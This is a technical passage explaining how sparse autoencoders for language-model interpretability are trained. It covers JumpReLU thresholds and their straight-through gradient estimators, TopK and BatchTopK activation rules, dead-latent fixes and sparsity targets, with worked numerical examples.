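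Wieciech and colleagues later found some practical problems when they trained ordinary gated SAEs with 32,768 latents for comparison with their own design. At one site in Pythia-1B, 63% of the latents were dead, as were 84% at one site in SmolLM3-3B. At another site, L0 fell to about 14 as λ increased, then rose to about 20, which makes it hard to choose a sparsity level in advance. Their gated SAEs reused the decoder directions as encoder weights, so the original design may behave differently.

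### Soft and hard thresholding

The threshold follows from the L0 penalty, so it is more than a practical fix. *AbsTopK* shows this by deriving SAE encoders from the proximal gradient method, an older way of computing sparse codes.

Suppose that the dictionary D is already fixed, and that we want the best code f for one activation. With strengths that can't be negative, the task is to minimise

½‖x − c − D f‖² + λ R(f)

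where R is a sparsity penalty. Ordinary gradient descent has trouble with R, which may have kinks or jumps. The proximal gradient method deals with the two parts of the loss in turn:

1. It takes a gradient step of size μ on the reconstruction error alone, which changes f to u = f + μ Dᵀ(x − c − D f).
2. It replaces u with the non-negative code v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² + μλ R(v).

The function that turns u into v is called the proximal operator of the penalty. It returns a code that is close to u but has a low penalty.

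If the method starts from f = 0 with a step size of 1, the first gradient step gives u = Dᵀ(x − c), the inner products of the centred activation with the dictionary directions. The first worked example used these inner products as pre-activations. The proximal operator then acts as the activation function, and its form depends on R.

**An L1 penalty gives a shifted ReLU.** For each latent, we minimise ½(v − u)² + λv over v ≥ 0, which gives max(u − λ, 0). This is the earlier shrinkage calculation with a factor of one half on the squared error.

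**An L0 penalty gives JumpReLU.** The loss is now ½(v − u)², plus λ if v is above zero. As before, this penalty causes no shrinkage, so the choice is between v = u, where the loss is λ, and v = 0, where it is ½u². Being active gives the lower loss when u is greater than √(2λ), so the operator is a JumpReLU with θ = √(2λ).

**A cap on L0 gives TopK.** If at most k latents may be active, leaving out a latent with a positive u adds ½u² to the loss. Keeping the k largest positive values unchanged and setting the rest to zero therefore minimizes the loss.

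With λ = 0.5, the L1 penalty subtracts 0.5 from each value and the L0 penalty sets a threshold of 1:

| Value before the operator | L1 penalty | L0 penalty | At most three active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In signal processing, soft thresholding shrinks every value that passes the threshold by a fixed amount, while hard thresholding leaves those values unchanged. The shifted ReLU and JumpReLU are, respectively, the non-negative versions of these. Without the restriction to non-negative strengths, the same derivation gives functions that also keep large negative values.

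The formula for the threshold depends on how the loss is written. *AbsTopK* multiplies the squared error by one half in its derivation, but *Jumping Ahead* does not. Without that factor, switching a latent off increases the error term by u² instead of ½u², so the threshold becomes √λ and an L1 penalty subtracts λ/2. For λ = 0.5, these are about 0.71 and 0.25.

The threshold found above for a gated latent is also 0.25. A gated SAE selects latents the way soft thresholding does, because its gate has an L1 penalty, but like hard thresholding it doesn't shrink their strengths. An L0 penalty with the same λ would switch the latent off at any strength below 0.71.

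### One step with learned weights

The derivation gives the exact best code if the dictionary directions are perpendicular and have length 1. In that case, no latent affects another's pre-activation, so the problem splits into a separate problem for each latent, and the first step solves them all.

When directions overlap, one step is usually not enough. In the earlier example of interference, two features each had a true strength of 1, and their directions had an inner product of −0.6. The first step gives 0.4 for both. If we ignore the penalty and keep going with the same step size, the second step gives 0.64, the third 0.784, and later ones approach 1. Each step removes some of the interference by comparing the activation with the current reconstruction, but an SAE's encoder takes only the first step.

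For an L1 penalty, the repeated version is called the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes it as a primitive single-layer recurrent network and says it is sure to converge to the best code. Convergence requires a small enough step size. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives the limit for an accelerated version of ISTA as 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. For M directions of length 1 in n dimensions, that eigenvalue is at least M/n. If the dictionary has 16 times as many directions as the activation has entries, the step size can be at most 1/16, but the derivation of the SAE encoder uses a step size of 1. So although the encoder has the form of a proximal step, it isn't simply the first step of a calculation that would converge if continued.

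With an L0 penalty, even many steps may not help. Suppose the threshold in the interference example is 0.5. Both latents start with pre-activations of 0.4, so the first step sets them to zero. Every later step then starts from zero again and gives the same result. Yet the correct code, with both strengths at 1, has a lower total loss than the empty code (0.25 compared with 0.4).

An SAE partly makes up for taking only one step by learning its weights. *AbsTopK* replaces Dᵀ with a free encoder matrix W, and −Dᵀc with a free bias b, so training can choose the weights for which a single step works best on typical activations. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show a limit to this in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, for data in which each feature is either present or absent and the activation contains random noise. They prove that if a feature's direction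 partly overlaps another's, no function of a single linear projection can give, for every activation, the exact probability that the feature is present, because the same projection is weaker evidence for the feature when another feature already accounts for it. The result applies to ReLU and JumpReLU latents, which each depend on one projection, but not directly to TopK, where a latent's output also depends on the other pre-activations.

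When the weights are learned, the penalty also doesn't fully determine the activation function. The derivation calls for a shifted ReLU in an L1 SAE, but a plain ReLU is enough because the learned bias can supply the shift. For a JumpReLU SAE, the derivation gives every latent the same threshold, √λ. But if training doubles a latent's encoder weights and bias and halves its decoder column, its threshold must also double to keep the reconstruction the same. Trained thresholds therefore need not be close to √λ, and the SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* learn a separate one for each latent.

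*AbsTopK* presents the derivation as an explanation of why JumpReLU and TopK SAEs perform better than ReLU ones. The derivation explains why they can avoid shrinkage, but it takes the dictionary as given, so experiments are needed to test whether these designs also learn better directions.

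## How can a threshold be trained when its gradient is zero?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues train JumpReLU SAEs on the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on L0:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ H(πᵢ − θᵢ)

Term i of the sum is 1 if latent i is active and 0 otherwise. The thresholds enter this loss only through step functions, once in the penalty and once in the JumpReLU that produces the code. The gradient of the loss with respect to the thresholds is therefore zero for almost every input, like the gradient of L0, and ordinary gradient descent would leave every threshold at its starting value.

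### Flat for each input, sloped on average

Suppose an isolated latent has a direction of length 1 and a pre-activation z that always equals the true strength of its feature. When the latent is active, it reconstructs the feature exactly and incurs a penalty of λ. When it is inactive, the squared error is z². With λ = 0.5 and z = 0.6, the loss is 0.5 for every threshold θ below 0.6 and 0.36 for every threshold from 0.6 upwards. At θ = 0.5, the slope of the loss with respect to θ is zero, even though raising the threshold to 0.6 would reduce the loss.

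Other inputs have their jumps in other places, and an average of many jumps can slope. Suppose the feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The expected loss is then

θ³/6 + λ(1 − θ/2)

The first term is the error on inputs below the threshold, and the second is the penalty for those above it. With λ = 0.5, the expected loss is 0.396 at θ = 0.5, 0.382 at θ = 0.71 and 0.417 at θ = 1. Gradient descent could minimize this expected loss.

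Raising θ slightly switches the latent off on inputs whose pre-activation was just above θ. For each of these inputs, the loss falls by the penalty λ and rises by an error of θ². The number of these inputs is proportional to p(θ), the probability density of the pre-activation at the threshold. The slope of the expected loss with respect to θ is therefore (θ² − λ) · p(θ), which is zero at θ = √λ. The proximal derivation in *AbsTopK* gives the same hard threshold for an L0 penalty.

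### What the derivative measures

In a real SAE the latents overlap. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove a version of the formula that covers this case:

∂E[L]/∂θ = (E[I | π = θ] − λ) · p(θ)

I = 2θ d·(x − x̂)

Here d is the latent's decoder direction, π is its pre-activation, and x − x̂ is the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

The quantity I is how much the squared error grows when the latent switches off at the threshold. Let r be the residual while the latent is active with strength θ. Switching the latent off changes the residual to r + θd, which raises its squared length by 2θ d·r + θ²‖d‖². The formula for I gives the same value if we set H(0) = ½, so that a latent exactly at its threshold counts as half active. The residual is then r + ½θd, and 2θ times its inner product with d is 2θ d·r + θ²‖d‖².

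The expectation E[I | π = θ] averages I over the inputs whose pre-activation is exactly θ, because moving the threshold slightly affects only those inputs. Subtracting λ accounts for the penalty removed by switching the latent off for each of them, and p(θ) accounts for how common they are. If switching the latent off adds less than λ to the error on average, the derivative is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold.

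This average also accounts for false positives. Suppose interference alone brings a latent's pre-activation up to θ, and the other latents already reconstruct the activation fully. Activating the latent would then add an error of θ², so I = −θ². If a quarter of the inputs at the threshold are like this and the rest contain the feature at strength θ, the average of I is θ²/2. With λ = 0.5, the threshold settles at 1 instead of 0.71. A latent that suffers more interference therefore needs a higher threshold, which is one reason to learn a separate threshold for each latent.

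### Replacing the derivative

We can't compute the formula directly during training, because the density is unknown and a batch will almost never contain an input exactly at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the derivative with a straight-through estimator (STE). An STE leaves a function unchanged when the network computes its output, but substitutes a made-up derivative in the backward pass, which computes gradients. Bengio, Léonard and Courville introduced the term in 2013, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the perceptron's learning rule, from 1958, can also be read as an STE.

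The name covers methods of very different rigour. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes a crude version, which simply treats the derivative of a step as 1, from one derived from a probabilistic model. The JumpReLU estimator also has a derivation behind it. It uses two pseudo-derivatives:

∂JumpReLU_θ(z)/∂θ → −(θ/ε) · K((z − θ)/ε)

∂H(z − θ)/∂θ → −(1/ε) · K((z − θ)/ε)

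The arrows mean "replaced in the backward pass by". K is a kernel, a function that sets how much each input contributes to the threshold's gradient, based on how far its pre-activation is from the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a rectangle function, which is 1 between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere, so an input contributes only if its pre-activation lies between θ − ε/2 and θ + ε/2. This window's width, ε, is called the bandwidth.

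These rectangles replace the infinitely narrow spikes that the exact derivatives would have at z = θ. Each rectangle has the same area as its spike. For the JumpReLU, that area is θ, the height of its jump.

The pseudo-derivatives lead to the expected-loss formula in three steps:

1. The squared error changes with the latent's strength at a rate of −2 d·(x − x̂). Multiplying this by the first pseudo-derivative gives I · K/ε.
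2. The penalty contributes λ times the second pseudo-derivative, which is −λ · K/ε.
3. Adding the two and averaging over a batch of N inputs gives

(1/(Nε)) Σₐ (I(xₐ) − λ) · K((π(xₐ) − θ)/ε)

If m inputs fall in the window, this equals m/(Nε) times the average of I − λ over those m inputs. The first factor estimates the density p(θ), like the height of a histogram bar centred on θ. The second estimates E[I | π = θ] − λ. Statisticians call this method kernel density estimation. So the average of the pseudo-derivative over a batch approximates the derivative of the expected loss, even though the pseudo-derivative is wrong for each input.

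The rectangle can also be interpreted in terms of a noisy threshold. If we added noise to the threshold, drawn uniformly from a range of width ε, the latent's probability of being active would change gradually as θ moved through the window. The second pseudo-derivative is the exact derivative of that probability. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* gives the same interpretation for pseudo-derivatives of this kind in general, as approximations to the true gradient of a noisy network.

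### One update, worked through

Take the isolated latent again, with θ = 0.5, λ = 0.5, a bandwidth of 0.1 and a batch of 10. The window runs from 0.45 to 0.55. Suppose two inputs fall inside it, with pre-activations of 0.48 and 0.52.

The input at 0.48 is just below the threshold, so the latent is inactive and the residual along d is 0.48. This gives I = 2 × 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.48, and I − λ = −0.02. At 0.52 the latent is active and reconstructs the feature exactly. The residual is zero, so I = 0 and I − λ = −0.5. The sum is −0.52, and Nε is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the estimated gradient is −0.52. Because the gradient is negative, gradient descent raises θ.

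The exact formula gives nearly the same answer. The density estimate is 2/(10 × 0.1) = 2, and (θ² − λ) × 2 = −0.5. Moving the threshold and placing the two inputs 0.02 on either side of it each time shows where the process settles:

| Threshold | Inactive input | Active input | Estimated gradient | Effect on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.52 | Rises |
| 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.73 | −0.02 | Almost none |
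| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.58 | Falls |

The threshold settles near √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

The inactive input gives a value of about 2θ² for I and the active one gives 0, so their average is close to the correct value, θ². In effect, the estimator averages the slope of the error just below and just above the jump. This works for a squared error because its slope changes at a constant rate between the two sides.

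It also makes the estimate noisy. At θ = 0.71, a batch with only the inactive input in the window would give a gradient of 0.48, and one with only the active input would give −0.5. The threshold keeps moving up and down even when it is at the right value, and it stays near that value only because each step is small.

### How wide should the window be?

A wide window includes inputs far from the threshold, where I and the density may differ from their values at the threshold, so the estimate is biased. A narrower window reduces this bias but contains fewer inputs, so the estimate is noisier.

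For an isolated latent whose feature has evenly spread strengths, the bias is easy to calculate. Inputs in the lower half of the window have an average strength of θ − ε/4 instead of θ, so the estimated gradient reaches zero where θ(θ − ε/4) = λ. To see the noise, suppose that the feature is present on 1% of tokens, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that each batch has 4,096 tokens:

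| Bandwidth | Where θ settles (ideal 0.707) | Average inputs in the window per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.708 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.720 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.843 | 20 |

With a bandwidth of 0.01, most batches give this threshold no gradient at all.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried several bandwidths and chose 0.001, which they also used for the initial thresholds. These values apply to activations rescaled to have a mean squared length of 1. They worked for models ranging from a single layer to Gemma 2 9B. Triangular, Gaussian and other common kernels gave similar sparsity-fidelity curves.

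*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept the default bandwidth of 0.001 for a large set of SAEs on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) used the same value for SAEs trained on medical text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also trains its thresholds with this estimator and lists the bandwidth as an extra setting to choose.

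However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a bandwidth of 1.0 on their synthetic data. Part of the difference is due to scale, since their activations have an average length of 28. Multiplying all activations by 28 also multiplies the pre-activations by 28, so the equivalent of the default 0.001 would be about 0.028. Their bandwidth is still about 36 times wider. They tuned it for the synthetic data. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that there are more principled ways to choose a bandwidth than trying several.

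### What each parameter learns from

A threshold has to stay positive, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues train its logarithm and compute θ as the exponential. A step of a given size in log θ then changes θ by a fixed percentage. This may make the thresholds slow to move, because the Adam optimiser keeps each parameter's average step size to at most about the learning rate, here 0.00007. For a threshold to rise from 0.001 to 0.1, its logarithm must increase by 4.6, which takes at least about 66,000 steps, or 270 million tokens at 4,096 tokens per step, even if every batch pushes the threshold in the same direction.

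A threshold can still fall below half the bandwidth, in which case the window extends below zero. To keep negative pre-activations out of the gradient estimate, Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply a ReLU before the JumpReLU. This doesn't affect the code, because the JumpReLU would have set those values to zero anyway. But the precaution seems incomplete, because the ReLU turns negative pre-activations into zeros, which are still inside such a window.

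The published pseudocode also computes the penalty differently from the formula. It applies the step function to strengths that have already been thresholded, so an input just below the threshold appears as 0 and usually falls outside the window. Only inputs above the threshold then contribute to the penalty's gradient. In the worked example, the input at 0.48 would contribute 0.48 instead of −0.02, the estimate would be −0.02 instead of −0.52, and the latent would settle near 0.5. Leaving out the inputs below the threshold roughly halves the effective λ. This makes little practical difference, since researchers adjust λ until they get the sparsity they want, but it matters to anyone checking a trained threshold against √λ.

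The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. Its step function is flat in both the pre-activation and the threshold, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues define a pseudo-derivative only for the threshold. The encoder weights, decoder and biases learn only from the reconstruction error. Gradients pass back through the JumpReLU using its ordinary derivative, which is 1 for an active latent and 0 for an inactive one. TopK SAEs also train these parameters only to reconstruct.

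A latent whose pre-activations all lie below the window gets no gradient for its threshold or weights, much like a dead ReLU latent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues still found few dead latents in their JumpReLU SAEs, even though they did not periodically reset dead latents during training.

### ProLU's gradient

The artificial gradients in Taggart's *ProLU* have no window. *ProLU* writes the activation function as

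ProLU(m, b) = m if m > 0 and m + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

where m is the pre-activation without a bias. When b is negative, the threshold is −b. Since the true derivative with respect to b is zero, *ProLU* tests two replacements. The first copies the ReLU and uses a derivative of 1 whenever the latent is active. The second treats the step function as if it had the derivative of a ReLU. For an active latent, this gives a derivative of m with respect to b, and changes the derivative with respect to m from 1 to 1 + m.

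With either replacement, every active input affects the threshold and no inactive input does. In the earlier batch, the input at 0.48, which the latent only just missed, would contribute nothing. With *ProLU*'s L1 penalty at λ = 0.5 and the second replacement, the input at 0.52 would contribute 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26 to the gradient for b. An accurately reconstructed input at 2 would contribute 1, even though no small change in the threshold would affect it. Both contributions push b down and the threshold up. Only an active latent whose strength is too low pushes the threshold down, so the error from missing a feature never directly affects the threshold.

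Taggart found the second replacement by experiment and only later derived it from an STE. Applying the artificial gradient to b alone worked significantly worse than also changing the gradient for m, and Taggart had no satisfying explanation. The results also suggest that training with these gradients doesn't simply minimise the training loss. ProLU SAEs had better sparsity-fidelity curves than ReLU SAEs when Taggart measured sparsity by L0. But when he measured it by the L1 penalty used to train both, ReLU SAEs were among the best at every level of sparsity. Taggart suggested that the invented gradients might happen to point towards a lower L0.

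Rajamanoharan and colleagues left ProLU out of their comparisons because Gao and colleagues had found that it reconstructed activations less accurately than gated or TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

### Anthropic's recipe

In January 2025, Anthropic published a different way to train JumpReLU SAEs. It keeps the rectangular window for the thresholds but changes the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ_S Σᵢ tanh(c fᵢ‖dᵢ‖) + λ_P Σᵢ ReLU(θᵢ − fᵢ)‖dᵢ‖

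The tanh function rises steeply from 0 and then levels off at 1. With Anthropic's setting of c = 4 and a direction of length 1, a strength of 0.1 adds 0.38 to the sum in the second term, a strength of 0.5 adds 0.96, and anything above 1 adds almost exactly 1. The penalty is therefore nearly a count for strong latents, and it shrinks them very little because it is almost flat at those strengths.

According to Anthropic's notes, the gradient flows through the estimator to all parameters, unlike in the original method. In the formulas, the derivative of the JumpReLU with respect to the pre-activation is still 1 or 0, and the window still applies only to the threshold. But the tanh penalty has a nonzero slope for active latents, so it also sends a gradient to the encoder weights and biases, and to the lengths of the decoder columns. This gradient acts mainly on weak latents, where the slope is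 steep.

With the new penalty, the estimator no longer has an exact link to the expected loss. For example, a latent might have a direction of length 1 and a threshold of 1.1. For inputs just below the threshold, the strength is 0 and the slope of the tanh is 4, while for inputs just above it, the slope is close to 0. The estimator averages the two slopes and multiplies by the height of the jump, which gives 2 × 1.1 = 2.2. The penalty actually changes by about 1 when the latent switches on, so it pushes the threshold more than twice as hard as it should, and the mismatch grows as the threshold rises. The push is still in the right direction, and researchers can compensate with a smaller λ_S, but without the exact link they have to judge the recipe by its results.

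The third term in the loss, the "pre-act loss", gives inactive latents a gradient. The printed formula uses the latent's output fᵢ, which is 0 for every inactive latent, so the term would mostly lower thresholds and shorten decoder columns. Its name suggests that Anthropic meant the pre-activation, in which case the term also trains the encoder to raise pre-activations that are below the threshold. Anthropic found the term extremely helpful for reducing dead latents. Its coefficient is small (0.000003) because it acts on every inactive latent, and most latents are inactive on any given input.

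The recipe also sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents are active per input at first, then raises λ_S steadily from zero throughout training. The bandwidth is 2, for activations scaled to have an average length of √n. With n = 4,096 entries, that length is 64, so the bandwidth is about 3% of it. The synthetic setting of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso comes to 3.6%, and the original default to about 0.1%. Anthropic says it hadn't tested all of these choices separately.

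The post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* describes one researcher's results with both recipes. With the original recipe, L0 barely responded to the penalty for roughly the first billion tokens, and training took about two billion. The original recipe also never worked in a toy model. With Anthropic's version, changing the penalty coefficient changed L0 without requiring such long training, and L0 in a toy model tended to settle near its true value. The slow start is consistent with the narrow window and the small steps in log θ, but the recipes differ in too many ways to say which change matters most.

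The original estimator doesn't always need billions of tokens. O'Neill and colleagues kept the bandwidth of 0.001 and trained on only 49 million tokens, using a squared penalty instead of a linear one. Their SAEs explained more of the variance on medical text than general-purpose SAEs, although they were also trained on much narrower data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained their SAEs on 200 million synthetic samples, with the wider window.

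### Aiming for a target L0

With a linear penalty, researchers can't know a JumpReLU SAE's L0 until they have trained it. They choose λ, see what L0 comes out, and try again if it isn't what they wanted. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the same pseudo-derivatives also work with a penalty that aims for a chosen value T:

λ(L0/T − 1)²

The slope of this penalty with respect to L0 is 2λ(L0 − T)/T², so it acts like a linear penalty whose coefficient depends on how far L0 is from the target. With λ = 1 and T = 50, the coefficient is 0.008 at an L0 of 60, zero at 50 and −0.008 at 40, where activating more latents lowers the penalty. On the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, the trained SAEs had L0 values close to their targets and about the same sparsity-fidelity curve as before.

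McDougall and colleagues use a similar penalty, λ(2/T)(L0 − T)², in *Gemma Scope 2*. They intend its slope to match that of the ordinary linear penalty when L0 is about twice the target. The printed formula has a slope of 4λ there, and its slope equals the linear penalty's λ at 1.25 times the target. They also penalize latents that are active very often. The estimator works for this penalty too, because a latent's frequency is the average of its step function over a batch.

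Both papers write the squared penalty for a single input. If the target is 50 active latents, a token with 40 and a token with 60 are both penalized, even though their average is on target. The loss therefore discourages the SAE from using more latents on complicated tokens than on simple ones, whereas a linear penalty allows this. Applying the squared penalty to the batch average would avoid the problem.

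Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid it by keeping the linear penalty and adjusting its coefficient, λ, during training. After each batch, a controller compares a running average of L0 with the target. It raises λ if L0 is too high and lowers it if L0 is too low. Each change is at most 0.03%, which still allows λ to grow about twentyfold in 10,000 steps. When L0 is already moving towards the target, the controller makes its adjustments 100 times smaller to avoid overshooting.

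### Smoother alternatives

One older way to avoid the bias from smoothing over the window is to make each on-off decision random. The expected number of active units then has an ordinary gradient, so no made-up derivative is needed. Louizos and colleagues used this in 2018 to apply an L0 penalty to a network's weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares an improved version with a TopK rule on a toy language-modelling task. The random version had a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. Under a strong penalty, it also often switched off all its weights and stopped learning, so the penalty needed a lower limit. These results are for sparse weights and could differ for an SAE's activations.

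Randomness can also disrupt the choice of latents. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) trained SAEs that add learned random noise to each latent before deciding which are active. They added the noise to get more robust dictionaries, not to improve gradients. With a JumpReLU, the noise moved L0 away from its target of 256. With TopK, two passes over the same token selected sets of latents that overlapped only slightly more than chance. Noise meant only to smooth the gradient could be much weaker, but it would have to be small compared with the differences that determine which latents are active.

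Researchers are still developing gradient estimators for discrete choices in general. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) develops lower-variance estimators for networks that pick one of several categories at random. The standard STE is biased in that setting because it treats the random choice as if it passed its input straight through. The JumpReLU estimator's bias has a different source and shrinks with the bandwidth, so these methods don't transfer to it directly.

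*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) replaces the threshold with a smooth curve. The activation function is a ratio of two polynomials, with negative outputs set to zero. All latents share the curve, which has 20 trainable parameters. Because the curve has no jump, ordinary gradients can train it.

They start from a trained SAE. If it is a JumpReLU SAE, they first divide each latent's encoder weights and bias by its threshold, subtract 1 from the bias, and multiply the decoder column by the threshold. The SAE's output stays the same, but every latent now switches on when its pre-activation passes 0, and its activation jumps from 0 to 1. A single steep curve can then approximate all the jumps while keeping reconstruction error within 1–3% of the original's. They then train all the parameters further at the same L0. In three language models, the resulting SAEs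 reconstructed activations better than the originals.

A steep curve still involves much the same trade-off as the bandwidth. A steeper curve is closer to a jump, but fewer inputs fall on the steep part and influence where it lies. The gain over JumpReLU SAEs may also have little to do with how the thresholds were trained. Yin and colleagues prove that their design can beat a JumpReLU SAE under certain assumptions, but in the proof they keep exactly the same latents active and improve only their strengths. And for JumpReLU SAEs, their method starts with thresholds that have already been trained, usually with a straight-through estimator.

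## What changes when the number of active latents is fixed?

JumpReLU training reaches its L0 indirectly, by moving thousands of thresholds. TopK builds the sparsity into the activation function instead. It ranks an input's pre-activations, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W (x − c))

At most k latents can be active, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. That removes shrinkage, the search for a good λ, and the loophole of lowering the penalty by scaling activations down and decoder columns up. Gao and colleagues still reset every decoder column to length 1 after each training step, but only because this slightly lowered the reconstruction error.

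Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the rule to small images of handwritten digits and toys before it was used on language models. Their autoencoder had no ReLU, so choosing the k largest values was its only nonlinear step. Gao and colleagues added a ReLU to rule out negative strengths. This made no visible difference to training, because the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive at reasonable values of k.

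### A threshold that moves

For any one input, TopK acts like a JumpReLU whose threshold lies between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest pre-activations. The threshold is the same for all latents but changes from input to input, so whether a latent is active depends on the other latents too. With k = 2, a pre-activation of 3 is too low if two others are 4 and 5, while 0.5 is enough if only one other is higher. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) notes that a latent can switch off because competitors outrank it, even though the evidence for its feature is as strong as before.

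Makhzani and Frey prove a condition under which the ranking picks the right latents. Suppose that an activation is exactly a sum of k dictionary directions of length 1, and that the encoder uses those directions as its weights. Let μ be the largest absolute inner product between any two directions. Interference then lowers the pre-activation of a latent that belongs in the code by at most kμ times the largest strength, and raises that of any other latent to at most the same amount. The right latents therefore come out on top if

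kμ ≤ (smallest strength) / (2 × largest strength)

With μ = 0.01 and features of equal strength, this covers up to 50 active latents. If the weakest feature is a tenth as strong as the strongest, it covers only up to five.

The guarantee is too weak for real SAEs. In a dictionary of 8,192 directions in 512 dimensions, μ can't be lower than about 0.043, so the guarantee holds only up to k = 11, even when all strengths are equal. But the proof assumes the worst case, in which all the interference adds up. Usually much of it cancels, and training can also give the encoder better weights than the dictionary directions.

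### Dead latents and AuxK

The reconstruction error sends gradients only to the k latents used in the reconstruction, so a latent that is never in the top k gets no training signal from it. Makhzani and Frey observed that when k is small, a few latents become assigned to groups of similar images in the first passes through the data. Training then improves those latents, which makes them more likely to be selected again, while the others stay unchanged. To prevent this, they started with k = 100 and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

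Gao and colleagues keep k constant and give dead latents a task of their own. Their auxiliary loss, AuxK, works as follows:

1. It identifies the latents that are currently dead.
2. It computes the error left by the main reconstruction, e = x − x̂.
3. It takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and decodes these alone to get ê.
4. It adds α‖e − ê‖² to the loss, with α usually 1/32.

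The dead latents thus learn to model what the other latents fail to reconstruct. This adds only about 10% more computation, because the encoder has already computed their pre-activations. Baker and Li use a version in which the error e is a constant in the backward pass, so AuxK trains only the dead latents.

In the first worked example, the two active latents left an error of (0, 0.5, 0) for the activation (2, 0.5, 1), with a squared length of 0.25. Suppose we add a dead latent whose encoder weights and decoder direction are both (0, 0.96, 0.28). Its pre-activation is 0.76, so it ranks third and is not selected when k = 2. Its decoded output alone is about (0, 0.73, 0.21), and subtracting this from the error reduces the squared length to about 0.10. The gradient then turns the latent's decoder direction towards (0, 1, 0), the direction of the error left by the active latents.

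AuxK can't guarantee that a dead latent becomes active again, because the latent's pre-activation must still reach the top k on some input. An SAE with few dead latents may also use its dictionary unevenly. In Baker and Li's TopK SAEs, 99% of latents were active at least once in a million tokens, but 75% were active less than a tenth as often as they would have been if all latents were equally common. Some unevenness is expected because many real features are rare.

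### One budget for the whole batch

TopK gives every token the same number of latents, regardless of how much there is to represent. Gao and colleagues listed this as a limitation and suggested constraining the average L0 instead. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) does this by keeping the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n inputs, wherever they occur.

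With two inputs and k = 2, the budget is four:

| Input | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| B | 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0.5 | 1 |

If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the values left out. Both methods use four active latents in total, but TopK leaves an error of 9.14 and BatchTopK leaves 0.39. TopK's error is larger because it uses a latent for the 0.5 in input B and has none left for the 3 in input A.

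In trained SAEs, the number of active latents does vary between tokens. One SAE from Bussmann and colleagues activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The tokens with very few active latents were mostly start-of-text markers, which carry little information.

However, BatchTopK allocates latents by the size of the pre-activations, which doesn't always reflect an input's complexity. If input B's activation were ten times as long, and the encoder had no bias, its pre-activations would be 10, 5, 3 and 1. Each input would then get two latents, although B would still contain the same features in the same proportions. Allocating by size makes sense for minimising squared error, because long activations produce large errors, but it is less clearly right for finding features. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tests SAEs that score latents by cosine similarity, which ignores length.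 At every budget from 10 to 160, these SAEs did 8–11% better than standard BatchTopK SAEs at predicting labelled properties from individual latents, but their latents were no easier to describe in words.

### From the batch to a single threshold

Ranking a whole batch is awkward after training, because a token's code depends on which other tokens are in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking with a threshold, θ. They run BatchTopK on a number of batches and set θ to the average of the smallest strength it keeps in each. In the batch above, that strength is 1. If three other batches give 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, θ is 0.85. A JumpReLU with this threshold still keeps three latents for input A and one for input B, but it can process each input alone.

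The finished SAE has the same activation function as the JumpReLU SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, but with one threshold for the whole dictionary instead of one per latent. If every decoder column has length 1, a latent's strength is also the length of its contribution to the reconstruction, so a single θ sets the same minimum contribution for every active latent. But a latent with more interference needs a higher threshold, as the derivative of the expected loss showed. A BatchTopK latent can become more selective only by lowering its encoder bias, which also lowers its strength when it is active. ReLU SAEs have the same problem, but it is milder here because the shared threshold already removes most weak false positives.

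BatchTopK needs no estimated gradient for its threshold, so researchers have no bandwidth to choose. They can also set the average L0 in advance, but that average holds only for text similar to the batches used to estimate θ. On other text, the fixed threshold may let through more or fewer latents. The method relies on the largest pre-activations being the most useful, and a latent just below the cutoff gets no signal that it would have helped.

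### Overfitting to k

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of changing k after training. Reconstruction error kept falling as they raised k slightly above its training value, but rose substantially when they raised it further. Training had shaped only the k largest values for each input, so the lower-ranked values that a larger k adds had not been trained to improve the reconstruction. When they replaced TopK with a fixed threshold after training, the threshold worked as well as TopK while L0 stayed below the training value of k, but worse above it.

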